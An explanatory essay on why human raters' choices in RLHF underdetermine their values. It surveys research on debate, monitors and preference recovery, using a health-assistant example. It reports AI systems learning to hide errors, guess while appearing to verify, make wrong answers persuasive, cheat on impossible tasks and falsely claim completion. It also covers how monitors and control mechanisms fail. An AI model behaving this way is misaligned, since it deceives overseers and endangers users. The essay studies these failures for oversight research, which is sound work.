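The guess matters because the trained assistant will answer questions that no rater has judged. Suppose most raters pick the reassuring answer. If they value calm more than safety, a developer who wants to follow their values should reward reassurance everywhere. If they instead value safety but wrongly think the tablets are harmless, the developer should reward safe advice. Golden questions can show that the raters got this pair wrong, but not which of these reasons led them to their choice.

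### Two explanations for every choice

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, proved that behaviour alone cannot settle such questions. They split a person into a reward function, which describes what the person wants, and a *planner*, which covers everything that turns wants into actions, including biases and errors. Any reward function fits any behaviour if the planner is chosen to suit it. Two explanations of one rater's choice illustrate the problem:

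- The rater wants patients to be safe and believes that answer A is safe, so the rater picks A.
- The rater wants patients to come to harm and believes that answer A is harmful, so the rater picks A.

The second explanation is absurd, but it fits the choice as well as the first and even implies that the rater understands pharmacology better. More data would not help, because the proof already assumes that the observer knows what the person would do in every situation.

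Scientists often choose between competing explanations by preferring the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes the planner and the reward function together. Reversing both the values and the planner adds almost nothing to the program, so the opposite explanation is about as simple as the original. Some useless explanations are even simpler, such as that the person wants nothing and acts by reflex, or that they want exactly what they do at every moment and so never make mistakes. A realistic account needs particular values and a long list of biases, so it probably takes a longer program, though Armstrong and Mindermann argue for this last claim without proving it.

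The same ambiguity appears in the Bradley-Terry formula if a number β is added for how reliably the rater picks the higher-scoring answer:

P(rater prefers B to A) = 1 / (1 + e^(−β(b − a)))

A rater picks B 75% of the time if β = 1 and B scores 1.1 above A, and also if β = −1 and B scores 1.1 below A. Ordinary RLHF rules out the second case by assuming that β is positive, meaning that raters pick the better answer more often than not. This is reasonable for the ordinary health pairs. But on the pairs with the persuasive flaw, raters pick the worse answer 80% of the time, so the same assumption leads the developer to conclude that the worse answer is better.

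### Assumptions that narrow the choice

Armstrong and Mindermann call the missing premises *normative assumptions*. They don't think the problem is hopeless. People constantly judge what others want and when they are mistaken, and these judgments often agree, so people must share assumptions that they did not learn from behaviour alone. A designer can choose among several normative assumptions.

The usual assumption is that all mistakes are random error, which fails on the pairs with the persuasive flaw.

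A more useful assumption is that new information changes people's beliefs but not their values. Suppose 80 of 100 lay raters pick the reassuring ibuprofen answer. After reading a pharmacist's note about the interaction, 15 of them still pick it. If the assumption holds, at least 65 of the original choices depended on a missing fact. The other 15 raters may value reassurance more, or may not believe the note. This test requires a correct source that raters trust, and nobody has one for the hardest questions, such as the treatment plan with nine medicines.

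The designer could also ask raters which of their own choices were mistakes, but their answers would depend partly on how the designer got them to reflect. Armstrong and Mindermann cite evidence that people disagree about what is rational, both between cultures and within them. Even the order of the questions can change how a person describes their own values.

Evidence about how a person reached a decision can help too. In one of the paper's examples, Alice holds a strong poker hand, but Bob is betting as if his is stronger. Alice calls. She may want to win money and be relying on the odds, or want to flatter Bob by losing to him and be relying on his confidence. Knowing which she relied on would help show what she wanted. Similarly, a record that a rater opened a drug reference before choosing is some evidence that they cared about safety. It isn't proof, and someone who cares about safety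 may see no reason to look anything up.

The health developer can easily assume that raters don't want to hurt patients. Preferences with two sensible explanations are harder to interpret. For example, raters who favour long answers may enjoy the detail, or they may take length as a sign that the writer was careful. In the first case the developer should reward length, and in the second it should reward accuracy and ignore length.

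### Raters who see only part of the work

Raters are more likely to hold false beliefs when they can't see everything the assistant did. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) describes an assistant that installs software and can redirect error messages so that they never reach the screen. A rater who sees no error thinks the installation probably worked and prefers that run to one with a visible error, so training teaches the assistant to hide errors.

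The health assistant could learn something similar if it checks a drug database before answering and raters see only what it sends to the user. Suppose a plain answer is worth 5 to the user if the lookup worked and 0 if the assistant guessed. A rater who sees a plain answer thinks there is an 80% chance the lookup worked, so the rater values the answer at 4.

| What the assistant does | True value | Rater's estimate |
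|---|---|---|
| Lookup works, plain answer | 5 | 4 |
| Lookup works, answer with a long log attached | 4.5 | 4.5 |
| Lookup fails, assistant says so | 2 | 2 |
| Lookup fails, assistant guesses | 0 | 4 |

When the lookup fails, the rater prefers the guess to the admission of failure. Lang and colleagues call the resulting behaviour *deceptive inflation*, because the assistant looks better than it is. When the lookup works, the rater prefers the answer with the log, which proves the assistant did its job but wastes the user's time. They call this *overjustification*, because the assistant gives up some real value to make a good impression.

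Lang and colleagues prove that at least one of these failures must occur whenever the policy that looks best to raters is not actually the best. The proof applies when the same events always give the rater the same view. It allows unlimited comparisons, so hiring more raters would not help. It also assumes that raters choose sensibly given their beliefs, which Lang and colleagues consider optimistic.

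A more suspicious rater would do better here. If raters thought that more than 60% of plain answers hid a failed lookup, they would value a plain answer at less than 2 and prefer the admission. The developer could tell them the true failure rate, but the figure would go out of date as the assistant learned to hide failures. It is simpler to show the rater whether each lookup worked. This gets harder when an assistant works for hours and produces thousands of lines of logs, because a rater with ten minutes can't read most of the log even if all of it is shown.

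### Modelling what raters believe

Another approach is to interpret each judgement according to what the rater thought had happened. *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (Lang and Forré, 2025) recalls an early experiment in which people watched videos of a simulated robot hand meant to grasp a ball. Some approved when the hand was only in front of the ball. A developer who knew that these people thought they saw a grasp could conclude that grasping was good, not hovering.

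Lang and Forré describe an output by its features. A rater's score is the sum, over all features, of how strong the rater believes each feature is multiplied by its weight, which is how much the rater cares about it. The output's true value uses the same weights but the features' actual strengths. A developer who knows what raters believed can therefore work out the weights from their scores, then apply them to the actual strengths.

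One example concerns code with security vulnerabilities. Suppose two programs work equally well and have the same vulnerability, but the rater notices it in only one.

| Program | Has a vulnerability | Rater notices it | Rater's score | Corrected value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | Yes | Yes | −3 | −3 |
| Second | Yes | No | 5 | −3 |

The scores show that a vulnerability lowers the rating by 8 points when the rater knows about it, so the second program's true value is 5 − 8 = −3. An ordinary reward model that detected the vulnerability in both programs would treat them as equally bad code with scores of −3 and 5, and would learn the average, 1. If the rater had never noticed a vulnerability in any program, the data would fit any weight on vulnerabilities, even one that rewarded vulnerable code.

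For the correction to work, the developer has to know:

- which features the raters care about;
- how strongly each feature is really present, including where raters can't tell;
- how strongly the raters believed it was present;
- that the raters' beliefs vary enough to separate the features, which means that they must notice each kind of serious flaw at least sometimes.

The developer must also be right that a score is the sum of separate contributions from each feature. Knowing the real features doesn't tell the developer how people want to trade them off, so the method can still be useful even though someone who can find every vulnerability could judge the code directly. A pharmacist, for example, can establish that an answer leaves out a drug interaction without deciding how much warmth is worth in a reply to a frightened patient. The method is most promising where an expert or a tool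 supplies the facts and ordinary people supply the weights.

Lang and Forré accept that nobody can write down a rater's beliefs exactly. They prove that a broader model of those beliefs is enough if it can represent everything the true model can and still leaves only one possible answer. They suggest building the broader model from the internal representations of a large AI model, and offer three ways to imitate a rater's beliefs. The developer could show the AI model only what the rater saw, tell it to think like a typical human evaluator, or use an earlier version of it in the hope that its blind spots are similar to the rater's.

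They call this step the most speculative part of their proposal and have not tested it. Telling a model to think like a layperson may change what it writes without changing its internal representations. The proposal also needs a model with correct information that raters lack, and for some questions that model would have to be far more capable than any person.

A developer can adopt one part of the proposal now by training its reward model only on what raters saw. That requires storing a copy of the rater's screen with every label, showing which parts of a log the software had collapsed.

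### When training finds the mistakes first

A blind spot that training exploits is harder to manage than a fixed one. In a 2024 experiment, Wen and colleagues found that RLHF made small models more convincing without making them much more correct. They also measured how often evaluators reached the wrong verdict.

| Task and source of the training reward | Wrong verdicts before RLHF | Wrong verdicts after RLHF |
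|---|---|---|
| Questions; judgements made without a time limit | 42.9% | 58.5% |
| Questions; public votes on chatbot answers | 40.8% | 48.2% |
| Programs; two simple tests | 31.3% | 45.7% |

The evaluators of the question-answering models were choosing between two possible answers, so an error rate of 58.5% is worse than chance. Paying for accuracy did not protect evaluators from a model that had learned what they found persuasive. A correct verdict on a question paid $3 and a wrong one $1.50. On programs, a correct verdict given with full confidence paid $9 and a wrong one $1.

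The evaluators' comments help explain what happened. After training, the question-answering model supported wrong answers with selective or invented evidence and with consistent but false arguments. The programming model's code was harder to read, contained fewer of the errors people usually look for, and passed the evaluators' own tests while failing others.

The programming result was partly built into the experiment. A pilot study had found that evaluators wrote an average of 2.4 simple tests per program, so Wen and colleagues rewarded the model for passing the two simplest tests. A model trained that way will get better at passing simple tests. Still, the reward was a reasonable imitation of how evaluators judged, since it correlated with their verdicts (0.59) almost as well as their verdicts correlated with one another (0.63).

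Wen and colleagues also tried to catch the misleading answers with a probe, a small classifier that reads a model's internal activity. The same method had almost perfectly detected a model that researchers had deliberately trained to write flawed code, but here it did no better than chance. A detector that works on deliberate deception may therefore miss errors that a model learned only because people approved of them.

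More capable models still behave in ways that could mislead a rater. *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl et al., 2026) cites Anthropic's report that Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat on 45% of a set of impossible coding tasks. OpenAI reported that GPT-5.5 falsely claimed to have finished an impossible coding task in 29% of samples. The developers caught this misbehavior, and the figures don't show whether training had made people worse at judging the models' work.

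### Errors that survive every check

Bowkis and colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute examine a plan to have AI systems do much of the research on making later AI systems safe. They argue that the plan could produce a convincing but badly wrong safety assessment even if no AI system were trying to sabotage it. They expect the remaining errors to get harder to find, because training on human approval removes the errors that reviewers notice and leaves mostly the kinds they miss. AI systems may also make mistakes that don't resemble human ones, or rely on arguments that people can't follow.

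Suppose 1,000 answers contain 100 dangerous errors, and raters catch 80 of them. Training then removes 72 of those 80 errors and none of the 20 that raters missed. That leaves 28 errors, of which raters catch only 8, so their catch rate falls from 80% to 29%. The assistant is much safer, so a falling catch rate does not by itself mean training has done harm. Wen and colleagues' models, by contrast, had barely improved.

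Bowkis and colleagues are equally worried about how people combine evidence. Suppose the health developer runs ten checks on a new assistant, and each has a 20% chance of missing a particular dangerous habit. If the checks are independent, the chance that all ten miss it is about one in ten million. But suppose there is a 5% chance that the checks share a false assumption that makes them all fail, perhaps because the same few pharmacists wrote every answer key. Then the chance that all ten miss the habit is about 5%, nearly half a million times higher, even though each check looks as reliable as before.

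An auditor who compares raters only in pairs may overlook a connection among the errors they miss. Suppose two raters each independently miss half of all errors, and a third misses an error exactly when the first two both catch it or both miss it. Any two of the three then look independent, but all three miss the same 25% of errors, instead of the 12.5% expected if the three were independent.

The argument is strongest for AI safety research, where the first clear sign of an error could be a catastrophe. The developer of a health assistant will eventually hear that patients have been injured and can then correct its standard. Bowkis and colleagues rely mainly on reasoning and examples, so they can't say how common undetected errors will be.

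### Allowing for mistakes in unknown places

In May 2025, Geoffrey Irving, who co-invented debate and is one of Bowkis's co-authors, outlined a way to allow for mistakes that nobody can locate. The designer assumes only that people are wrong on at most a small fraction, ε, of questions.

In Irving's version of debate, Alice defends a claim and Bob attacks it. They break the claim into smaller questions until they reach some that a person can answer. Irving adds a rule that lets Bob replace the person's answers on any set of questions that makes up no more than ε of the total. If people are wrong on no more than ε of the questions, Bob can choose exactly the ones they get wrong. In theory, with debaters of unlimited ability, Alice can win only with an argument that would survive any such set of wrong answers.

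Suppose Alice claims that the nine-drug treatment plan is safe. If her case depends entirely on a person's answer that two of the drugs do not interact, Bob can overrule that answer and win. She needs an argument that holds up even if some of the answers are wrong.

Bob can't list every question he would overrule, because there are too many possible questions. Irving proposes freezing a copy of Bob at the start and asking it, one question at a time, whether it would overrule the person. The copy returns to its frozen state after each question, so it can't change its choices as the debate develops. The developer also asks the copy about a sample of other questions to check that it doesn't overrule too many. But the copy would need to have worked out much of its strategy in advance, which may be too hard, and Irving did not know how to avoid this.

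Irving explains that the weak point is ε, because an error rate has to be a fraction of some particular set of questions. Suppose 1% of ordinary health questions are about unusual drug combinations, and people get all of those wrong and the rest right. Debaters trained to win may learn to steer towards those combinations. If 40% of the questions they put to people are about them, people's error rate rises from 1% to 40%, though their knowledge hasn't changed.

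| ε is 1% of | What Bob can overrule | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary questions | Every question about the unusual combinations, or 40% of those in the debates | False claims lose, but so do true claims about those combinations |
| Questions in the debates | 1% of the questions in the debates | People's answers to another 39% are wrong and stand |

The rule is safe when measured against ordinary questions, but it may stop debaters from establishing anything on the subjects where people most need help. If it is measured against the questions in the debates instead, it is safe only if ε is raised to 40%, which would rule out most arguments. The questions in the debates are at least easier to define than ordinary questions, because the developer can read them from the transcripts.

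The first problem may be worse than it appears in the table. Even if the supporting questions are spread across many subjects, any one debate depends on only a tiny share of all the questions that people could ask. If Bob chooses after hearing the claim, he may be able to overrule every answer that matters to the claim.

The researcher Wei Dai asked how an experiment could measure ε when many of the questions have no known answers. Irving replied that a team with more time and expertise can sometimes produce more accurate answers, which would let the developer estimate ε roughly if it knows which set of questions to sample. For example, a panel of clinicians could re-judge 500 questions for $60,000, at the earlier price of $120 per ruling. If the panel found five errors, the estimate would be 1%, and the developer could be 95% confident that the rate of errors the panel can recognise was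 below about 2.1%. The study would still miss any mistake that the panel shared with the original raters.

Irving's other suggestion was to raise ε until debates stop making useful progress, then lower it a little. He conceded that this was not a great option. With this method, the developer can find how much protection is possible while debates stay useful, but not how often people are wrong. If debates stop being useful when ε exceeds 3%, but people are wrong on 5% of questions, the developer will choose an ε that is too low.

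### Working with a monitor whose bias is unknown

Economists have a different way to deal with hidden information, called *robust mechanism design*. The designer looks for rules that lead to a good result for any private preferences within some range that the participants might have. *Mechanism Design for Alignment and Control* (Bergemann, Koh and Morris, 2026) applies this to a strong AI system that a weaker monitor oversees.

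A health version could be about how strong a warning should be, with the right strength somewhere between 0 and 1. The strong assistant knows the right strength but prefers a warning that is 0.3 too strong. The monitor doesn't know the right strength, but it can see the assistant's bias, perhaps by reading its written reasoning. The monitor also prefers a warning that is too strong, but only by 0.1. Each party's loss is the square of the distance between the actual warning and the one it prefers.

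| What the monitor controls | Developer's average loss |
|---|---|
| Nothing; the assistant always gives a warning of 0.5 | 0.083 |
| Whether to trust the assistant or impose a warning of 0.5 | 0.090 |
| Which warnings the assistant may give | 0.063 |
| Any reward for the assistant | 0.010 |
| A choice from the developer's special menu of rewards | 0 |

If the monitor can only approve or reject, it approves the assistant because it shares some of the assistant's bias, and the developer does worse than if it ignored both. Letting the monitor choose rewards freely works much better in this example, but the monitor uses that freedom to get warnings that are 0.1 too strong.

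The special menu removes this last error even if the developer doesn't know the monitor's bias, as long as it knows a limit on how large the bias could be. It works as follows:

1. The monitor reports the assistant's bias by choosing a reward from the menu.
2. The reward cancels the reported bias. If the report is true, the assistant gives the right warning.
3. The reward also contains a trap. If the report leaves some of the bias in place, the assistant will sometimes prefer an absurd warning, far outside the normal range.

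Suppose the absurd warnings are at 1.8 and −0.8. If the monitor reported the assistant's bias as 0.2 instead of 0.3, the assistant would be left with the bias of 0.1 that the monitor wants. The monitor would then get its favourite warning whenever the right strength was below 0.9, but above 0.9 the assistant would choose the warning at 1.8. The monitor's average loss would be 0.056, compared with 0.010 for a true report, so it tells the truth. Absurd warnings at these values keep any monitor truthful if its own bias is at most about 0.17 in either direction.

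| What the result assumes | Does it hold for human raters? |
|---|---|
| The monitor sees the assistant's bias exactly | Rarely. Raters often approve a flaw because they don't see it |
| The monitor's own bias is a preference, with a known limit | No for mistakes, which are not preferences, and nobody knows a limit |
| The monitor foresees how the assistant will respond to each reward | Doubtful for a contractor judging hundreds of pairs |
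| The assistant knows the right action and fully maximises its reward | Only roughly true of trained models |
| Every loss is a squared distance on a single scale | Too simple for an answer that can be warm, wrong and long |
| The assistant can take the extreme actions | Possible, but dangerous if they include bad medical advice |

The menu also works badly if the monitor makes an honest mistake. If it wrongly believes that the assistant's bias is 0.2, the assistant gives an absurd warning 10% of the time, and the developer's average loss is 0.081, about the same as ignoring the assistant and always giving a warning of 0.5. Without the trap, the same mistake would lead to a loss of only 0.010. The trap deters the monitor from hiding what it knows, but it makes the loss from an honest mistake eight times as large.

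Bergemann and colleagues call their examples deliberately stylised, and the examples may fit a person less well than an AI monitor that can read another model's reasoning. Their result still shows that a designer can sometimes manage without knowing a participant's preferences. It is harder to manage without knowing what mistakes raters make, because a reward can change what they want to report but not what they can notice.

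### Recovering raters' criteria from their choices

Designers can at least look for patterns in the labels they already have. *What's In My Human Feedback?* (2025), by Rajiv Movva and colleagues, presents a tool that does this without needing a list of suspected biases. It uses a sparse autoencoder, a model that breaks the numerical representation of a text into many features, only a few of which are active at once. The tool describes features that differ between the answers in each pair and estimates how each affects raters' choices. It found that Reddit users tended to like jokes and informality, while annotators of the HH-RLHF dataset disliked them. It also found that users of a public chatbot-comparison site tended to vote against refusals, even when the other answer was harmful.

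A developer could run such a tool before training and decide which of the discovered preferences it wants the assistant to learn. On the health comparisons, the tool might show that a reassuring tone makes raters more likely to choose an answer. The developer could not tell from this result whether raters like reassurance for itself or take it as a sign of safety, since both would produce the same pattern. The tool might also miss the real flaw, an unmentioned drug interaction, because an omission leaves no words to detect.

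Written reasons can help separate values from beliefs. "B would frighten my mother" is about what the rater values. "A is fine because ibuprofen is sold without a prescription" contains a belief about safety that a pharmacist can correct. An auditor can also check the reasons when the choice looks normal. Asking for a sentence on every judgement would be expensive, but the developer could ask for one on a random 5% of them.

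However, people don't always know their reasons. In a study Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson published in 1977, shoppers compared identical pairs of stockings and tended to choose the pair on the far right. When asked why, they talked about the stockings' quality, and none mentioned position. The weak link between stated criteria and choices in the CoVal follow-up is another reason for caution. Raters who know an auditor will read their reasons may also write what the standard says instead of their actual reasons.

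The developer can test a suspected reason by changing one thing at a time. Suppose the tool shows that reassuring answers win 65% of the time. The developer writes 200 pairs of answers that contain the same facts and differ only in tone. Three raters judge each pair, and three others judge it with a pharmacist's note saying that both answers are equally safe. At $2 a judgement, this costs $2,400. If the reassuring answers win 65% of the time without the note and 52% with it, most of the preference probably came from a belief about safety, and the developer should not reward the tone for its own sake. If they still win 65% of the time with the note, raters probably like the tone itself.

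This test again assumes that information changes beliefs and not values. It also works only for features somebody has already named, so it could not find a drug interaction that nobody on the project knows about.
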